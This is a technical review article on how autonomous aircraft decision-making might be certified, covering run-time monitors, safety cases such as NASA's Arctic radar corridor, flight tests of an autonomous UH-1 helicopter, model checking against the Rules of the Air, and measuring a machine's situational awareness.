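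Alves and colleagues cite a mathematical result that explains why this is attractive. Let p be the probability that the main system fails when needed, and q the probability that the monitor contains any fault at all. The probability P that the main system fails and the monitor fails to catch it is then at most their product:

P ≤ p × q

If p is 1 in 1,000 and q is 1 in 100, the combined probability is at most 1 in 100,000. Engineers can multiply p and q because a monitor with no faults works in every situation. They cannot simply multiply the failure rates of two fairly reliable systems, because the same difficult situation may cause both to fail.

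This holds only for the property the monitor checks, and only if the monitor's information is correct. If the monitor and the engine share a sensor that has missed a glider, the monitor will approve a turn towards the glider.

The monitor must also act early enough for the fallback to work. Suppose the fallback is a turn that takes 20 seconds to get the aircraft clear, and another aircraft is closing at 240 knots. The monitor has to switch to the fallback while the two are at least 1.33 nautical miles apart, so the sensors must detect the other aircraft before then. Designers could make the monitor switch earlier, but it would then interrupt more good decisions, and each unnecessary turn may bring the aircraft closer to other traffic.

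### Refuelling from a tanker

In June 2021 officials from the US armed forces, NASA and the FAA met online for two days with manufacturers and universities to work through an example. Costello and Adams report that the group chose an unmanned aircraft taking fuel in flight from a tanker, which trails a hose with a basket, called a drogue, at the end. Demonstrations in 2006 and 2015 had shown that unmanned aircraft could do this with little human involvement. Those flights had only interim clearances, which depend on extra precautions and are not meant for general fleet use. The participants wanted a route to a permanent clearance with no human supervising the task.

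In the resulting plan, the aircraft uses satellite navigation relative to the tanker to reach a position 5 to 20 feet behind the drogue. A camera and a neural network then locate the drogue, and the aircraft guides its fuel probe into it. After contact, the aircraft pushes the drogue forward about ten feet so that fuel can flow.

The two boundaries are a keep-out zone around the tanker and a "corridor of autonomy" behind it. The corridor has room for the drogue's usual position and for small deviations. The aircraft may act autonomously only if doing so will keep it inside the corridor. A deterministic monitor tracks the positions of both aircraft throughout the task.

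As long as the monitor works, the neural network can therefore misjudge the drogue and spoil the refuelling without steering the aircraft into the tanker. Certifying the network itself is a separate problem. The plan also depends on a tanker that helps the other aircraft measure the distance between them, which a glider without a transponder does not do. The participants agreed only on a framework for a hypothetical aircraft.

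According to Costello and Adams, the US military can formally accept the remaining risk when software has not been through all the recommended development and testing. Civil certification does not allow this, so a civil applicant would have fewer options than the Navy.

### When the aircraft loses its picture of the traffic

Noticing that a working sensor has missed an aircraft is much harder than noticing that a sensor has stopped working. Alves and colleagues discuss the same problem in self-driving cars. No independent device can confirm that a car's vision system has interpreted the whole scene correctly. But a monitor can use the car's position and a map to check whether the vision system reports what should be there, such as a petrol station on the left. A match shows that the system is interpreting its surroundings with some accuracy, though not that it has found every hazard.

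An unmanned aircraft could similarly check whether its camera detects the aircraft that are broadcasting their positions. If the camera repeatedly missed them, that would be good evidence of a fault. Repeatedly detecting them would be weaker evidence that it can detect gliders, which may be smaller and harder to see than the aircraft in the check.

Once the aircraft has noticed the loss, it needs a fallback, but the fallback may depend on the missing information. Alves and colleagues cite Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected and handed control to the pilots. The pilot flying misinterpreted the situation and stalled the aircraft, and everyone on board died. A more autonomous aircraft could have given the pilots the option of letting it fly straight and level. But Alves and colleagues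 conclude that nobody can guarantee safe flight without reliable airspeed. Their best suggestion is to estimate airspeed from satellite positions and recent readings, and to hold a fixed pitch and thrust as a last resort.

An aircraft that has lost track of traffic can hold its course, climb or turn for home, but each of these takes it through airspace that it cannot check. So stating that the aircraft "reverts to predetermined behaviour" does not show that the fallback is safe. The applicant needs some other protection that still works, such as a second sensor of a different kind, a controller who can warn others, or airspace that other aircraft are unlikely to enter.

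### A radar in the Arctic

NASA needed a safety case when it sent unmanned aircraft to study sea ice off Alaska in 2013. FAA policy called for human observers, on the ground or in a chase aircraft, to watch for traffic, but NASA proposed using an air-defence radar instead because the location was remote and the weather extreme. *Assuring Ground-Based Detect and Avoid for UAS Operations*, by Denney, Pai and colleagues, describes the safety case. The FAA approved it, and to the team's knowledge it was the first successful one for civil flights in US airspace using ground-based detect and avoid.

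The aircraft flew through a corridor 17 nautical miles long, one wide and up to 2,000 feet high. The main claim was that the radar would detect an intruder early enough for the unmanned aircraft to leave the corridor before the intruder arrived. In the worst case, the aircraft would be near the middle, eight nautical miles from either end. Flying at 70 knots into a headwind, it would need 411 seconds to get out, plus 30 seconds if it had to turn round. The team assumed that intruders would fly no faster than 250 knots. At that speed, an intruder covers 30.65 nautical miles in 441 seconds. With a margin of one nautical mile, the radar had to detect intruders 31.65 nautical miles away.

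The manufacturer specified a radar range of 40.5 nautical miles, but in test flights with a light aircraft the range was only 33. This was still enough, but it left 1.35 nautical miles to spare instead of almost nine, and a 250-knot aircraft covers 1.35 nautical miles in about 19 seconds. The operator therefore had less time to judge whether an intruder would cross the corridor, so the team launched only after the radar had shown clear airspace for a set period and further intrusions looked unlikely.

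The radar stood at the southern end of the corridor and did not cover all of the airspace to the north. From the distances given, an intruder from due north would come into radar range about 16 nautical miles from the northern end. At 250 knots it would arrive in roughly four minutes, but the unmanned aircraft might need more than seven to get out. Denney and colleagues considered this very unlikely, because the intruder would come from international airspace and would have to contact air traffic control first. That may well have been reasonable in the Arctic, but the argument depends on the location and would not apply in a busier place.

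The team found 26 new scenarios that could lead to a mid-air collision. One of the two worst was a radar failure while an aircraft was returning through the corridor. The fallback was to continue at the same height and speed, and to ask air traffic control to track the aircraft and warn others. The aircraft carried a transponder to help with this, but a controller might not be in contact with every light aircraft nearby. The remaining risk from losing the radar is listed as "High / Medium" in the table of hazards, although high risk is unacceptable on the team's own scale.

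The FAA's approval also left the decision with people. A person watched the radar display and announced whether the airspace was clear, and pilots on the ground ordered any manoeuvre, following procedures written beforehand. The case is good evidence that a regulator will accept a sensor in place of an observer's eyes, but it did not address the premises about software choosing within limits.

### Counting barriers

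For later flights in California, NASA added a model of how accidents develop. Clothier, Denney and Pai explain it in *Making a Risk Informed Safety Case for Small Unmanned Aircraft System Operations*. They draw it as a bow tie, with the loss of control over a hazard in the middle. For traffic, this is the moment when two aircraft are no longer safely separated. Possible causes, such as another aircraft entering the area or the drone leaving it, are on the left, and a collision is on the right. Barriers on the left are meant to prevent the loss of separation, and those on the right are meant to stop it from becoming a collision.

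The regulator approved these flights beyond visual line of sight, at up to 700 feet over a sparsely populated part of the Central Valley. It had asked for additional assurance that the most critical barriers were fit for purpose, and the team supplied this as structured arguments.

Counting barriers can overstate safety, because two barriers that each fail to stop one threat in 100 together let through one in 10,000 only if their failures are independent. Clothier and colleagues give a separate argument that surveillance and avoidance are independent, based partly on diverse designs and data and on managing causes that could disable both. But avoidance still depends on surveillance, because nobody can start a manoeuvre to avoid a glider that surveillance has missed. An autonomous aircraft that used the same sensor for its decisions, its monitor and its fallback would have this problem throughout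 its safety case.

### Confirmation bias

People who write a safety case usually want the system approved, so they may look mainly for evidence that it is safe. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has criticised safety cases for encouraging this, and recommends that analysts try to show that the system is unsafe. In the best-known example, a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official *Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the safety case had missed serious dangers, and that the people involved had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

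Alves and colleagues want reviewers to argue against the safety case and search for "defeaters", facts that would make its conclusion false even if the evidence was sound. For the avoiding manoeuvre, a reviewer might look for an encounter in which all five premises seem to hold and the aircraft still collides, perhaps because the other pilot turns the same way. Where unknown hazards may remain, Alves and colleagues would rather leave a visible gap in the argument than pretend it is complete.

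Leaving out the explicit argument would not remove the bias. Denney and colleagues note that the FAA's preferred format focuses on evidence and often leaves the reasoning implicit, which makes a weak step harder to find. The Alaskan radar test shows the value of trying to prove a claim wrong. If the team had trusted the manufacturer's figure, it would have counted on 7.5 nautical miles of range that it did not have. Independent challenge matters even more for a new decision engine, because it has no service record to reveal what its designers overlooked.

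### Safety cases for many different flights

NASA needed a team of specialists to produce its safety cases, and most drone operators do not have one. *A Family-Based Approach to Safety Cases for Controlled Airspaces* (Hunter, Gohar and colleagues, 2025) proposes generating the cases from templates. Part of its model has 51 features, such as those describing the pilot, vehicle, mission and weather, which combine into 288,202 valid variants. When an operator asks to enter a controlled airspace, software would fill in a template for that flight and list the evidence required. Without that evidence, the drone could not enter. For instance, if a drone's specifications do not mention rain, the software would assume that the drone can fly only in dry weather.

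The worked examples cover only the pilot and the weather. A certified pilot with enough flight hours satisfies the pilot template, because Hunter and colleagues trust such a person to make the more detailed safety checks. An aircraft without a pilot could not satisfy it this way. The weather template compares the forecast with the drone's limits and accounts for its battery, but does not cover other traffic. An autonomous aircraft would also need a traffic template. Its manufacturer can give a single figure for wind but not for detection range, because the range an aircraft needs depends on how fast the other aircraft in the area fly.

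## Can a pilot's judgement be written down and tested in flight?

A safety case for handing over a pilot's decisions depends on written requirements that capture what the pilot does. Costello's project produced requirements for one such decision, where to land a helicopter at an unprepared site. Naval commanders accepted these requirements on paper. In flight tests, an autonomous helicopter working to similar requirements landed itself about 80 times. But it rejected sites that a pilot could have used, and on two departures a safety pilot had to take over to keep it away from trees.

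Even qualified pilots find it difficult to land at an unprepared site, such as an open field beside a road or a gap between city buildings. In *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Decision-Making*, Costello and Xu note several fatal accidents over 15 years in which naval pilots' decisions led to a failed landing.

### The SWEEP checks

Helicopter pilots in the US Navy and Marine Corps assess an unprepared site with a checklist, SWEEP, which stands for size and slope, wind, elevation, escape route and power.

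From about 200 feet above the ground, the pilot judges whether the helicopter will fit and which objects on the site matter. Rotor downwash will blow a tumbleweed away, but a tall bush under the fuselage can tip the aircraft over. A slope can also tip it over, because one side of the landing gear touches first and becomes a pivot. Wind is more of a problem than for an aeroplane, because a helicopter lands with little forward speed and may tolerate only 5 to 10 knots from the side, and the wind often shifts close to the ground. Elevation matters because engines lose performance with height.

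The pilot also picks an escape route in case a vehicle or an animal moves onto the site. If there is no escape route, the crew will give up some low-priority missions. Finally, the pilot compares the power needed to hover with the power the engines can produce that day. Trainees practise all this in 17 events totalling 36 flight hours.

Costello and Xu turned the checklist into a state machine, which is a list of the states a system can be in and the events that move it from one to another. The decision engine would work through these steps:

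1. Check the fuel. If there is only enough to reach a safe landing field, return to base.
2. Select a site and run the SWEEP checks on it.
3. Plan a route to a hover point above the site.
4. Fly the route and keep repeating the checks.
5. Descend from the hover and keep repeating the checks until touchdown.

If a check fails in step 2 or 3, the engine starts again with another site. If one fails in step 4 or 5, the helicopter first flies its escape route back to the starting point. The sequence can end only in a safe landing or a return to base.

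Costello and Xu wrote eight assessments, each with a yes-or-no answer. The limits suit a restricted version of the Navy H-60 helicopter's capabilities.

| Assessment | Condition for a pass |
|---|---|
| Size | A circle 75 feet across |
| Slope | At most 5 degrees nose to tail and 2 degrees side to side |
| Obstructions | Nothing in the circle that would hinder a safe landing |
| Wind | A headwind of 2 to 20 knots and a crosswind below 5 knots |
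| Power | A margin of 10% throughout the approach and landing |
| Elevation | Below 3,000 feet above sea level |
| Approach route | A valid route from the starting point to the hover point |
| Escape route | A valid way back to the starting point from the approach |

Eight yes-or-no answers can combine in 2⁸ = 256 ways, and only one combination, eight passes, permits a landing. The limits form the clearance envelope. On an empty football field, for example, the engine could land anywhere between the two 15-yard lines. Nobody could predict the exact spot, but officials would know it would be clear of the goalposts.

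Some of these short rules leave a lot out. Taken literally, the wind limit rules out still air, although Costello and Xu's own example of an easy landing on the football field includes calm wind. The approach route has to avoid other traffic as well as obstacles, so one of the eight answers contains another reserved decision.

### What the theorem prover checked

Costello and Xu first laid out the specification as a table, to show that every combination of conditions leads to exactly one outcome. Otherwise the engine might have two conflicting instructions, or none. They then used PVS, a theorem prover, a type of program that checks each step of a logical argument. They broke a successful landing into ten conditions and applied the PVS model to 11 imaginary sites. The model accepted the one site that met all ten conditions and rejected the other ten, each of which failed a single condition.

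This result follows almost directly from the way Costello and Xu wrote the rules, because a site that must meet ten conditions is ruled out if it fails one. The exercise gives officials a traceable record of the requirements, but they state that it does not formally verify the software. In the model, a condition such as "the slope is adequate" is either true or false. PVS did not test whether a sensor can measure the slope, or whether the flight software follows the specification.

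The protocol depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the sensors give the engine adequate situational awareness, which bad weather or a malfunction could take away. The second is that the engine can tell threatening obstructions from harmless ones, as a pilot does when judging the tumbleweed and the bush. The protocol doesn't describe how to make that judgement.

Costello and Xu showed the protocol to four naval commanders who had the authority to qualify helicopter aircraft commanders. All four agreed that the assessments were sufficient for an engine to make this landing safely if the assumptions held. The commanders had also helped to develop the requirements, so their review was not independent.

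### Flight tests of an autonomous UH-1

Better evidence about those assumptions comes from a helicopter that flew before Costello and Xu published their protocol. The American company Aurora Flight Sciences built a decision engine, TALOS, for AACUS, an autonomous cargo programme of the US Office of Naval Research. It installed TALOS in a modified UH-1 helicopter meant to bring supplies to Marines in the field. The FAA allowed the flights only with a qualified pilot on board.

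In *Autonomous Flight-Test Data in Support of Safety of Flight Certification*, Costello, Jewell and Xu used SWEEP to judge the records of 21 flights. They were not testing the eight assessments, and TALOS did not run them. TALOS did check size, slope, obstacles and wind, and it planned an escape route, but the tests did not evaluate elevation or power.

TALOS mapped each site in three dimensions with lidar, a laser scanner. Its contract set wide margins. The contract required a landing circle with a radius of 10 metres and another 10 metres between that circle and the nearest obstacle. The resulting clear circle is 131 feet across and has about three times the area of Costello and Xu's 75-foot circle for a helicopter of similar size. The contract also limited the slope to 3 degrees, although the UH-1 can land on a slope of 6 degrees. TALOS treated an object 11 inches high as a large obstacle.

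The developmental test consisted of six flights at the Marine base at Quantico, Virginia, between 11 December 2017 and 24 January 2018. The test team put equipment cases on the sites as obstacles. During some approaches, someone drove a golf cart into the landing area, and the helicopter broke off and flew its escape route. It made 33 autonomous landings without violating the contract's requirements. To pass, Costello and colleagues required 25 landings and no approach that the safety pilot had to abort because of a violation. They gave the system only a notional pass because nobody had applied for a Navy clearance.

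Thirty-three landings are a small sample. If each landing had the same independent chance of failing, 33 successes would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of almost 9%. A helicopter that failed one landing in ten would have about a 7% chance of reaching the pass mark of 25 landings without a failure.

The flights also revealed a weakness that the pass mark did not cover, which was that TALOS stopped looking once it found a spot that met its requirements. On the first flight it chose one spot too close to a road and another too close to people on the ground, and the safety pilot took over and picked better ones. On the next flight the pilot overrode it to land nearer senior Marine officers who were waiting to see the helicopter. Although TALOS's last choice was not unsafe, the naval officers whom the researchers consulted expected a qualified pilot to pick the best spot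 available, because a better spot leaves more room for error. Costello and colleagues recommend adding a cost function, a formula that scores the acceptable spots so that the software can compare them.

The operational test was harder. In April and May 2018 the helicopter made 15 flights at Twentynine Palms, a Marine base in the Californian desert, and 10 of them directly supported a large exercise. Marines chose the landing sites, and nobody had cleared the brush. Costello and colleagues count 46 autonomous landings in their text, but the rows of their table add up to 47.

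Some of these flights went very well. On 8 May the helicopter flew its first complete resupply mission for Marines in the field. A week later it landed in a full brownout, in which the rotor raises so much dust that the crew cannot see the ground. The team had worried that the dust would block the lidar and make the helicopter break off landings unnecessarily, but this did not happen.

Vegetation was more of a problem. On the first desert flight, TALOS found an acceptable landing spot at only two of four sites. The safety pilot thought the UH-1 could have landed at the other two, but only with good judgement and close crew coordination. On a later flight to deliver water, TALOS had trouble finding a spot among plants, some of which a trained pilot would have dismissed as harmless, and the safety pilot had to land the helicopter manually.

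On another flight, Marines had marked the landing spot on a dirt runway with sandbags, which is standard practice. TALOS treated the sandbags as obstructions and chose a different spot. The safety pilot took over and landed at the marked spot so that the helicopter could refuel.

Costello and colleagues found the system unsuitable for the task as programmed and concluded that the Navy would not have cleared it. Senior officers who qualify pilots saw the results and all agreed that the system could not make decisions reserved for pilots. The comparison is limited because one test pilot flew every flight, and that pilot's opinion was also the standard for the desert landings. However, a committee of flight-test experts reviewed the data before drawing the conclusions.

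### The trees at Quantico

The most dangerous failures happened on departure, during the controlled flights that resulted in the notional pass. Costello describes two of them in the dissertation.

On 12 December 2017, the day before a demonstration for senior officials, the helicopter took off from a simulated base for its next destination. It had misjudged the height of the trees in its path. The safety pilot took over as it neared them, flew past them and switched the autonomous system back on. On 23 January 2018 the helicopter planned a departure route through some trees, and the pilot had to take over again. Costello writes that it would otherwise have had an accident. Shortly afterwards it flew autonomously for more than half an hour.

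The lidar detected the trees quickly, but TALOS then took seconds to add them to its internal height map and plan a route around them. A qualified pilot could have done this in a fraction of the time. The delay mattered most when the helicopter turned towards its departure heading while hovering, because the trees had been outside the scanner's field of view until then. The team added a pause at takeoff to give the software time to catch up, and the problem did not recur.

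The test matrix shows no aborted approaches on either day. It counted only landing approaches that the pilot aborted because of a violation, so a takeover during departure did not affect the score. The sandbag flight also has a zero in this column, and the water delivery has no row. A record of every takeover, with the phase of flight and the reason, would have shown much more clearly how far the helicopter depended on its pilot.

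A run-time monitor that used the same late map would not have detected the error either. Costello thought that awareness might be linked to the quality of sensor data, and then simulated the effect of sensor errors. The fault at Quantico, however, was slow processing rather than an inaccurate sensor.

The pause worked because trees do not move. If another aircraft is closing at 240 knots, it gets 405 feet nearer during each second that the software spends building its map.

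### Checking software against the Rules of the Air

Flight tests cover only some of the situations an aircraft may meet. Patchett, Jump and Fisher (2015) point out in *Safety and Certification of Unmanned Air Systems* that such tests guarantee nothing about the rest, while certification guidance for large aircraft allows a catastrophic failure no more than once in a billion flight hours. Researchers at the University of Liverpool have therefore tried model checking, in which a program checks every possible execution of some software, or of a model of it, for one that breaks a rule. They applied it to the part of the software that makes a pilot's decisions, because engineers already have established ways to certify airframes and automatic flight controls.

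In *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Webster, Fisher and colleagues began with three of Britain's Rules of the Air, two of which can conflict. Pilots who meet head-on must turn right, but pilots near an aerodrome must turn left unless they have other instructions. The team therefore applied the left-turn rule only when nothing is approaching. A human pilot would probably make that exception without thinking, but someone has to write it into the software.

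In a larger study, Webster, Cameron and colleagues, in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, checked 23 properties. Some came from the Rules of the Air and others from interviews with experts about airmanship, the good practice that people expect of a competent pilot. The software under test was an agent, a program with stored "beliefs", goals and plans. These words are metaphors for data and instructions, but they make it possible to trace why the program chose something. One property was:

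□(B intruder ⇒ ◇B emergency avoidance)

Here □ means "always", B means "the agent believes" and ◇ means "now or at some later time". Whenever the agent believes there is an intruder, it must eventually believe it has switched to emergency avoidance.

Webster and colleagues used this one formula for three legal duties, which are to turn right when meeting another aircraft head-on, to take all possible measures against a collision, and not to fly dangerously close to another aircraft. The formula contains no direction, distance or deadline, so an agent that reacted a minute late would still satisfy it. The researchers justify the translation by assuming that the sensor always detects the intruder, that a separate planner always finds a safe route and that the flight controls follow it, assumptions that cover much of what a pilot does to avoid traffic.

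They did check one distance, a minimum separation of 500 feet. They modelled a head-on encounter in which the intruder never changes course, and varied the sensor's range from 16,700 to 20,000 feet in steps of one metre. The aircraft stayed at least 500 feet away every time. At the longest range, the closest approach was 1,129 feet in the model but only 820 feet in a more detailed flight simulation. The model had allowed the aircraft to change heading instantly. With a realistic rate of turn, its figure fell to 929 feet, still 109 feet more than in the simulation. If the minimum had been 1,000 feet, the aircraft would have met it in the first model but not in the simulation.

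Adding detail to the model does not always improve the check. A detailed model may never produce a head-on intruder, and the checker then never examines how the agent responds to one. Too little detail can produce spurious failures. *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (2021) describes a similar check of software for the AW609, an aircraft with tilting rotors. Without a model of how the aircraft flies, the checker produced failures such as the altitude staying at zero at full throttle.

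Model checking can find errors that ordinary simulation misses. The Liverpool agent was supposed to delete each fuel reading after using it, but once in each mission it failed to. It could then have held two different readings and approved a route that the aircraft did not have enough fuel to fly. The simulated flights never revealed this, because the aircraft always started with plenty of fuel. The model checker found the error in under six minutes. After the researchers corrected the program, the checker needed almost two hours to confirm that no execution in the model still contained the error. The time can grow very quickly with the number of choices in a program, and according to *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020), a complete search becomes impossible for a large enough program.

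The tree incidents were a different kind of failure. According to *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013), the most important thing to verify is that an agent never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe. As far as Costello's account shows, TALOS met that standard at Quantico. It planned a route through the trees because they were not yet correctly mapped, and a proof about its choices would not have corrected the map.

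The check can include the sensors by assigning probabilities to their possible errors. *Autonomous Agent Behaviour Modelled in PRISM* (2016) demonstrates this for an unmanned aircraft, with figures from small simulations. The result depends on how well those figures describe the real sensors, which only measurements can establish.

The rules are also hard to translate. The British regulations ran to about 15,000 words, and *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) dismisses a complete formal version as impractical. In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) also thought that nobody could yet turn written standards into specifications that software tools could check. Length is probably the smaller obstacle, since better tools could do much of the translation. But some rules depend on likelihood or on what the other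 pilot intends, and people would still have to agree on what such rules require of a machine. Even then, following the Rules of the Air would be only part of the evidence needed for certification, as Webster and colleagues acknowledge.

### Helicopter trials in 2026

Several full-size helicopters have now flown autonomously. *Autonomous Black Hawk Demonstrates Obstacle Avoidance* (Ryan, 2026) reports on flight tests in Tennessee with technology from Near Earth Autonomy. The helicopter avoided obstacles, followed the terrain and landed autonomously, and people could change its mission remotely. In October 2026 Airbus and its partners announced a seventh flight test of an unmanned UH-72 cargo helicopter, which they had controlled from widely separated places (press release in Seapower Magazine, *Airbus U.S. Demonstrates Distributed Ground Control Capabilities During Latest Autonomous Flight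 Test*, 2026).

The US Army wants to convert existing UH-60L Black Hawks to fly with or without pilots. One of them has navigated and landed without assistance (Sampson, 2026, *Autonomous Black Hawk navigates, lands without assistance*).

These trials show that autonomous landing no longer depends on one experimental UH-1, but they are closer as demonstrations to the flights at Quantico than to those at Twentynine Palms. A fair comparison with a qualified pilot would need landings at sites the developers had not chosen and a count of how often a person stepped in.

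Costello's own later work, with Adams, turned to the refuelling example, where less depends on judging what an unfamiliar object is.

### Were the rules at fault, or the demonstrator?

Many of the failures in the desert can be traced to the contract, which required far more clear ground than the UH-1 needs, so TALOS rejected sites where the helicopter would have fitted. TALOS was also not programmed to prefer a good site to an adequate one. Aurora could have changed both, and could have programmed the software to recognise marker sandbags, but it built TALOS to demonstrate a technology, not for service. A single demonstrator with such wide margins cannot show that written rules are unable to capture a pilot's judgement.

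Costello and colleagues nevertheless suspect a deeper problem. In their view, the judgement that commanders look for in a pilot is hard to quantify or program, and the software failed in conditions that its developers had not considered. Such repairs cover only the cases someone has already noticed. A repair for sandbags, for example, might not cover a site that Marines mark with coloured panels or whatever else they have to hand.

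The shrubs suggest that the difficulty lies in recognising objects. "Ignore anything that the downwash will blow away" is a good rule and easy to write, but to follow it, the software must tell a loose tumbleweed from a rooted bush of the same height. A longer rulebook would not help it do that. Written rules could therefore cover much more of the landing decision than they did in TALOS, but only if the aircraft can recognise what the rules refer to.

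Landing is also fairly forgiving for a cautious machine. If a helicopter cannot tell whether a shrub is dangerous, it can return to its holding point and try another site, though it may lose time or miss a delivery. An aircraft trying to work out whether a faint radar return is a glider or a flock of birds cannot back off in the same way, because the object keeps moving.

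## How can an aircraft's awareness be measured?

Engineers can measure an autonomous aircraft's situational awareness more directly than a pilot's, because they can read its computed picture of the traffic and compare it with the true positions. Costello and Xu, in *Relating Sensor Degradation to Vehicle Situational Awareness for Autonomous Air Vehicle Certification* (2021), did this in a simulation to find how large sensor errors could become before the picture was too poor for a particular decision. In service, nobody knows the true positions, so the aircraft has to estimate its own error. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 have found several ways these estimates can understate the error.

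### Perception, comprehension and projection in a machine

*Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies Endsley's three parts of awareness to self-driving cars. It equates perception with the software that interprets sensor data. Projection overlaps with much of planning, because a car must predict where other road users will go to choose a good path. An unmanned aircraft's software has similar stages, and testers can score each of them.

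| Part of awareness | What the aircraft computes | What testers can score |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Detections, and a track for each aircraft with its position and velocity | The share of aircraft it detects, and the distance between each track and the true position |
| Comprehension | What kind of aircraft it is, what it is doing and who has to give way | The share of correct answers |
| Projection | A predicted path, with a margin for uncertainty | How often the other aircraft stays within the margin |

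The usual tool for tracking is a Kalman filter. It predicts the next sensor reading from the other aircraft's last estimated position and velocity. When the reading arrives, the filter moves its estimate part of the way towards it, going further if the sensor is precise and the prediction was uncertain. It also calculates how uncertain the new estimate is, normally as an ellipse around the position. When several sensors contribute, the result is a fused track.

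*Demonstrating ViSafe* (2025) describes a detect-and-avoid system that works this way with several cameras. Its software finds an intruder in one camera's image, estimates its distance and uses that to calculate its three-dimensional position. Kalman filters combine these positions across the cameras and send the intruder's position and velocity to a safety controller 24 times a second.

*Online Monitoring and Risk Assessment of Non-Cooperative UAVs* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds simple forms of comprehension and projection. Its system tracks a small drone from the ground with radar, cameras and radio receivers. It runs several models of the drone's motion at once, such as flying at constant velocity, accelerating and turning at various rates. A model becomes more probable when its predictions fit the readings, so a rising probability for a turning model suggests that the drone has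 started to turn. The software then calculates the region the drone could reach over the next few steps and scores how far it will stay from a no-fly zone. A negative score means the drone will enter the zone. In the paper's experiments, the system gave earlier warnings and more accurate tracks.

An aircraft could apply the same calculations to the traffic around it, but recognising a turn is a small part of comprehension. A pilot might also understand that the turning aircraft is a glider circling in rising air, and expect it to keep circling. The motion probabilities also reflect more than what the drone is doing, because the software adjusts them when the drone comes near a no-fly zone.

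### How researchers measure a pilot's awareness

*A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments* (Nguyen, Lim and colleagues, 2018) sorts the methods for measuring people's situation awareness into six groups. In one well-established method, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, researchers freeze a flight simulator at a random moment and blank the displays. The pilot answers questions about the situation, and the researchers compare the answers with what was happening in the simulator. This gives an objective score, but it interrupts the flight and is hard to do in a real aircraft. It may also measure memory more than awareness.

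Researchers can ask the pilot questions without stopping the task, but a question about traffic may prompt the pilot to look for it. Pilots' ratings of their own awareness after the flight are easy to collect and don't interrupt the task. However, pilots who performed well tend to rate their awareness as good. They also easily forget the periods when it was poor and cannot report what they never noticed.

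The other three methods are indirect. Observers can rate a pilot's behaviour, but they can't see what the pilot has understood. Researchers can infer awareness from performance, though an experienced pilot may perform well despite poor awareness. Eye trackers record where a pilot looks, but people sometimes look at an object without noticing it.

The freezing method suits a machine better than a person. Testers can read every track at any instant of a recorded flight, without interrupting the software or relying on its memory, and compare the tracks with satellite-navigation positions logged aboard the other aircraft. But they can read only what the software represents. If it has no category for a glider on tow, testers cannot tell from its tracks whether it has determined which aircraft must give way.

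The uncertainty that tracking software calculates for its own estimates is the machine equivalent of a pilot's self-rating, and neither accounts for aircraft that have gone undetected. Performance is also a poor guide to a machine's awareness, because a drone could cross an empty sky without a collision even if it could not detect other aircraft.

### From pilot opinion to design targets

Costello and Xu took their approach from the history of handling qualities, or how easily and precisely a pilot can fly an aircraft. In the 1920s and 1930s, engineers doubted that they could write objective standards for something that depended on pilots' opinions. By the 1940s they had specifications with measurable limits, such as a limit on how steeply the force on the control stick could rise.

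The Cooper-Harper scale later gave test pilots a consistent way to report their opinions. After flying a task, the pilot answers a series of fairly unambiguous questions that lead to a rating from 1 to 10. Ratings of 1 to 3 mean the handling is satisfactory. Ratings of 4 to 6 mean the handling has shortcomings but performance is still satisfactory. Ratings of 7 to 9 mean even adequate performance takes maximum effort, and a 10 means the aircraft is uncontrollable. A US military specification links these levels to properties that engineers can calculate, such as how the aircraft's nose oscillates after a disturbance, so a designer can aim for good handling before any pilot has flown the aircraft.

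The Navy adapted the scale for automatic carrier landings. Pilots rate their confidence in the system, which must score 3 or lower to pass. Aurora's team used the same scale for its autonomous helicopter, and the two times the safety pilot took over near trees scored 5 and 6. A designer can tell from such a score that something is wrong, but not how accurate the sensors need to be. Costello and Xu wanted a figure for the accuracy required.

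### Withdrawing from an approaching threat

In Costello and Xu's simulation, an unarmed drone watches the ground on behalf of friendly troops. When a threatening aircraft comes within 20 nautical miles, the drone must withdraw, but it can keep working and return later. At 10 nautical miles, it must flee and cannot come back. The troops lose its support if it acts too early, and the threatening aircraft may attack it if it acts too late.

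The threat starts 60 nautical miles away and flies straight at the drone at 300 knots, with both at 20,000 feet. The drone stays in one place and tracks the threat with only an infrared sensor and a radar. Costello and Xu gave each sensor errors in azimuth (the horizontal direction), elevation and range. They set the standard deviation of each of the six errors to 3, 5 or 7 (degrees for azimuth and elevation, nautical miles for range). They ran all 3⁶ = 729 combinations and recorded the distance between the fused track and the threat's true position when the threat was 20 and 10 nautical miles away.

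These errors are large. At 20 nautical miles, a 5-degree error shifts the threat's apparent position 3.2 km to one side, and a range error of 5 nautical miles shifts it 9.3 km. But the filter combines many readings. With all six errors at 5, the fused track was only 516 m from the true position, according to the full results in Costello's dissertation.

Costello and Xu then used regression to find the weights that best predict the distance from the six errors. The predictions, in metres, are:

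D₂₀ = −528.337 + 57.427A + 54.105E + 4.653R + 54.649a + 61.384e − 10.208r

D₁₀ = −441.693 + 49.665A + 46.854E − 4.607R + 47.578a + 53.085e − 15.638r

A, E and R are the infrared sensor's errors in azimuth, elevation and range, and a, e and r are the radar's. Adjusted R-squared, roughly the share of the variation between runs that a formula accounts for, was 0.822 at 20 nautical miles and 0.818 at 10.

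Four senior naval officers with long experience of such withdrawals advised on how much error was acceptable, which led to limits of 800 m for the decision to withdraw and 400 m for the decision to flee. Costello and Xu also tried the formulas on 25 new runs with randomly chosen errors. The predictions were off by an average of 6.2% at 20 nautical miles and 9.3% at 10, so Costello and Xu allowed a 10% margin, which lowered the limits to 727 m and 363 m. They consider the drone's awareness sufficient for a decision if the predicted distance is below the limit for that decision.

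Suppose all six errors are 5:

D₂₀ = −528.337 + 5 × 222.010 ≈ 582 m

D₁₀ = −441.693 + 5 × 176.937 ≈ 443 m

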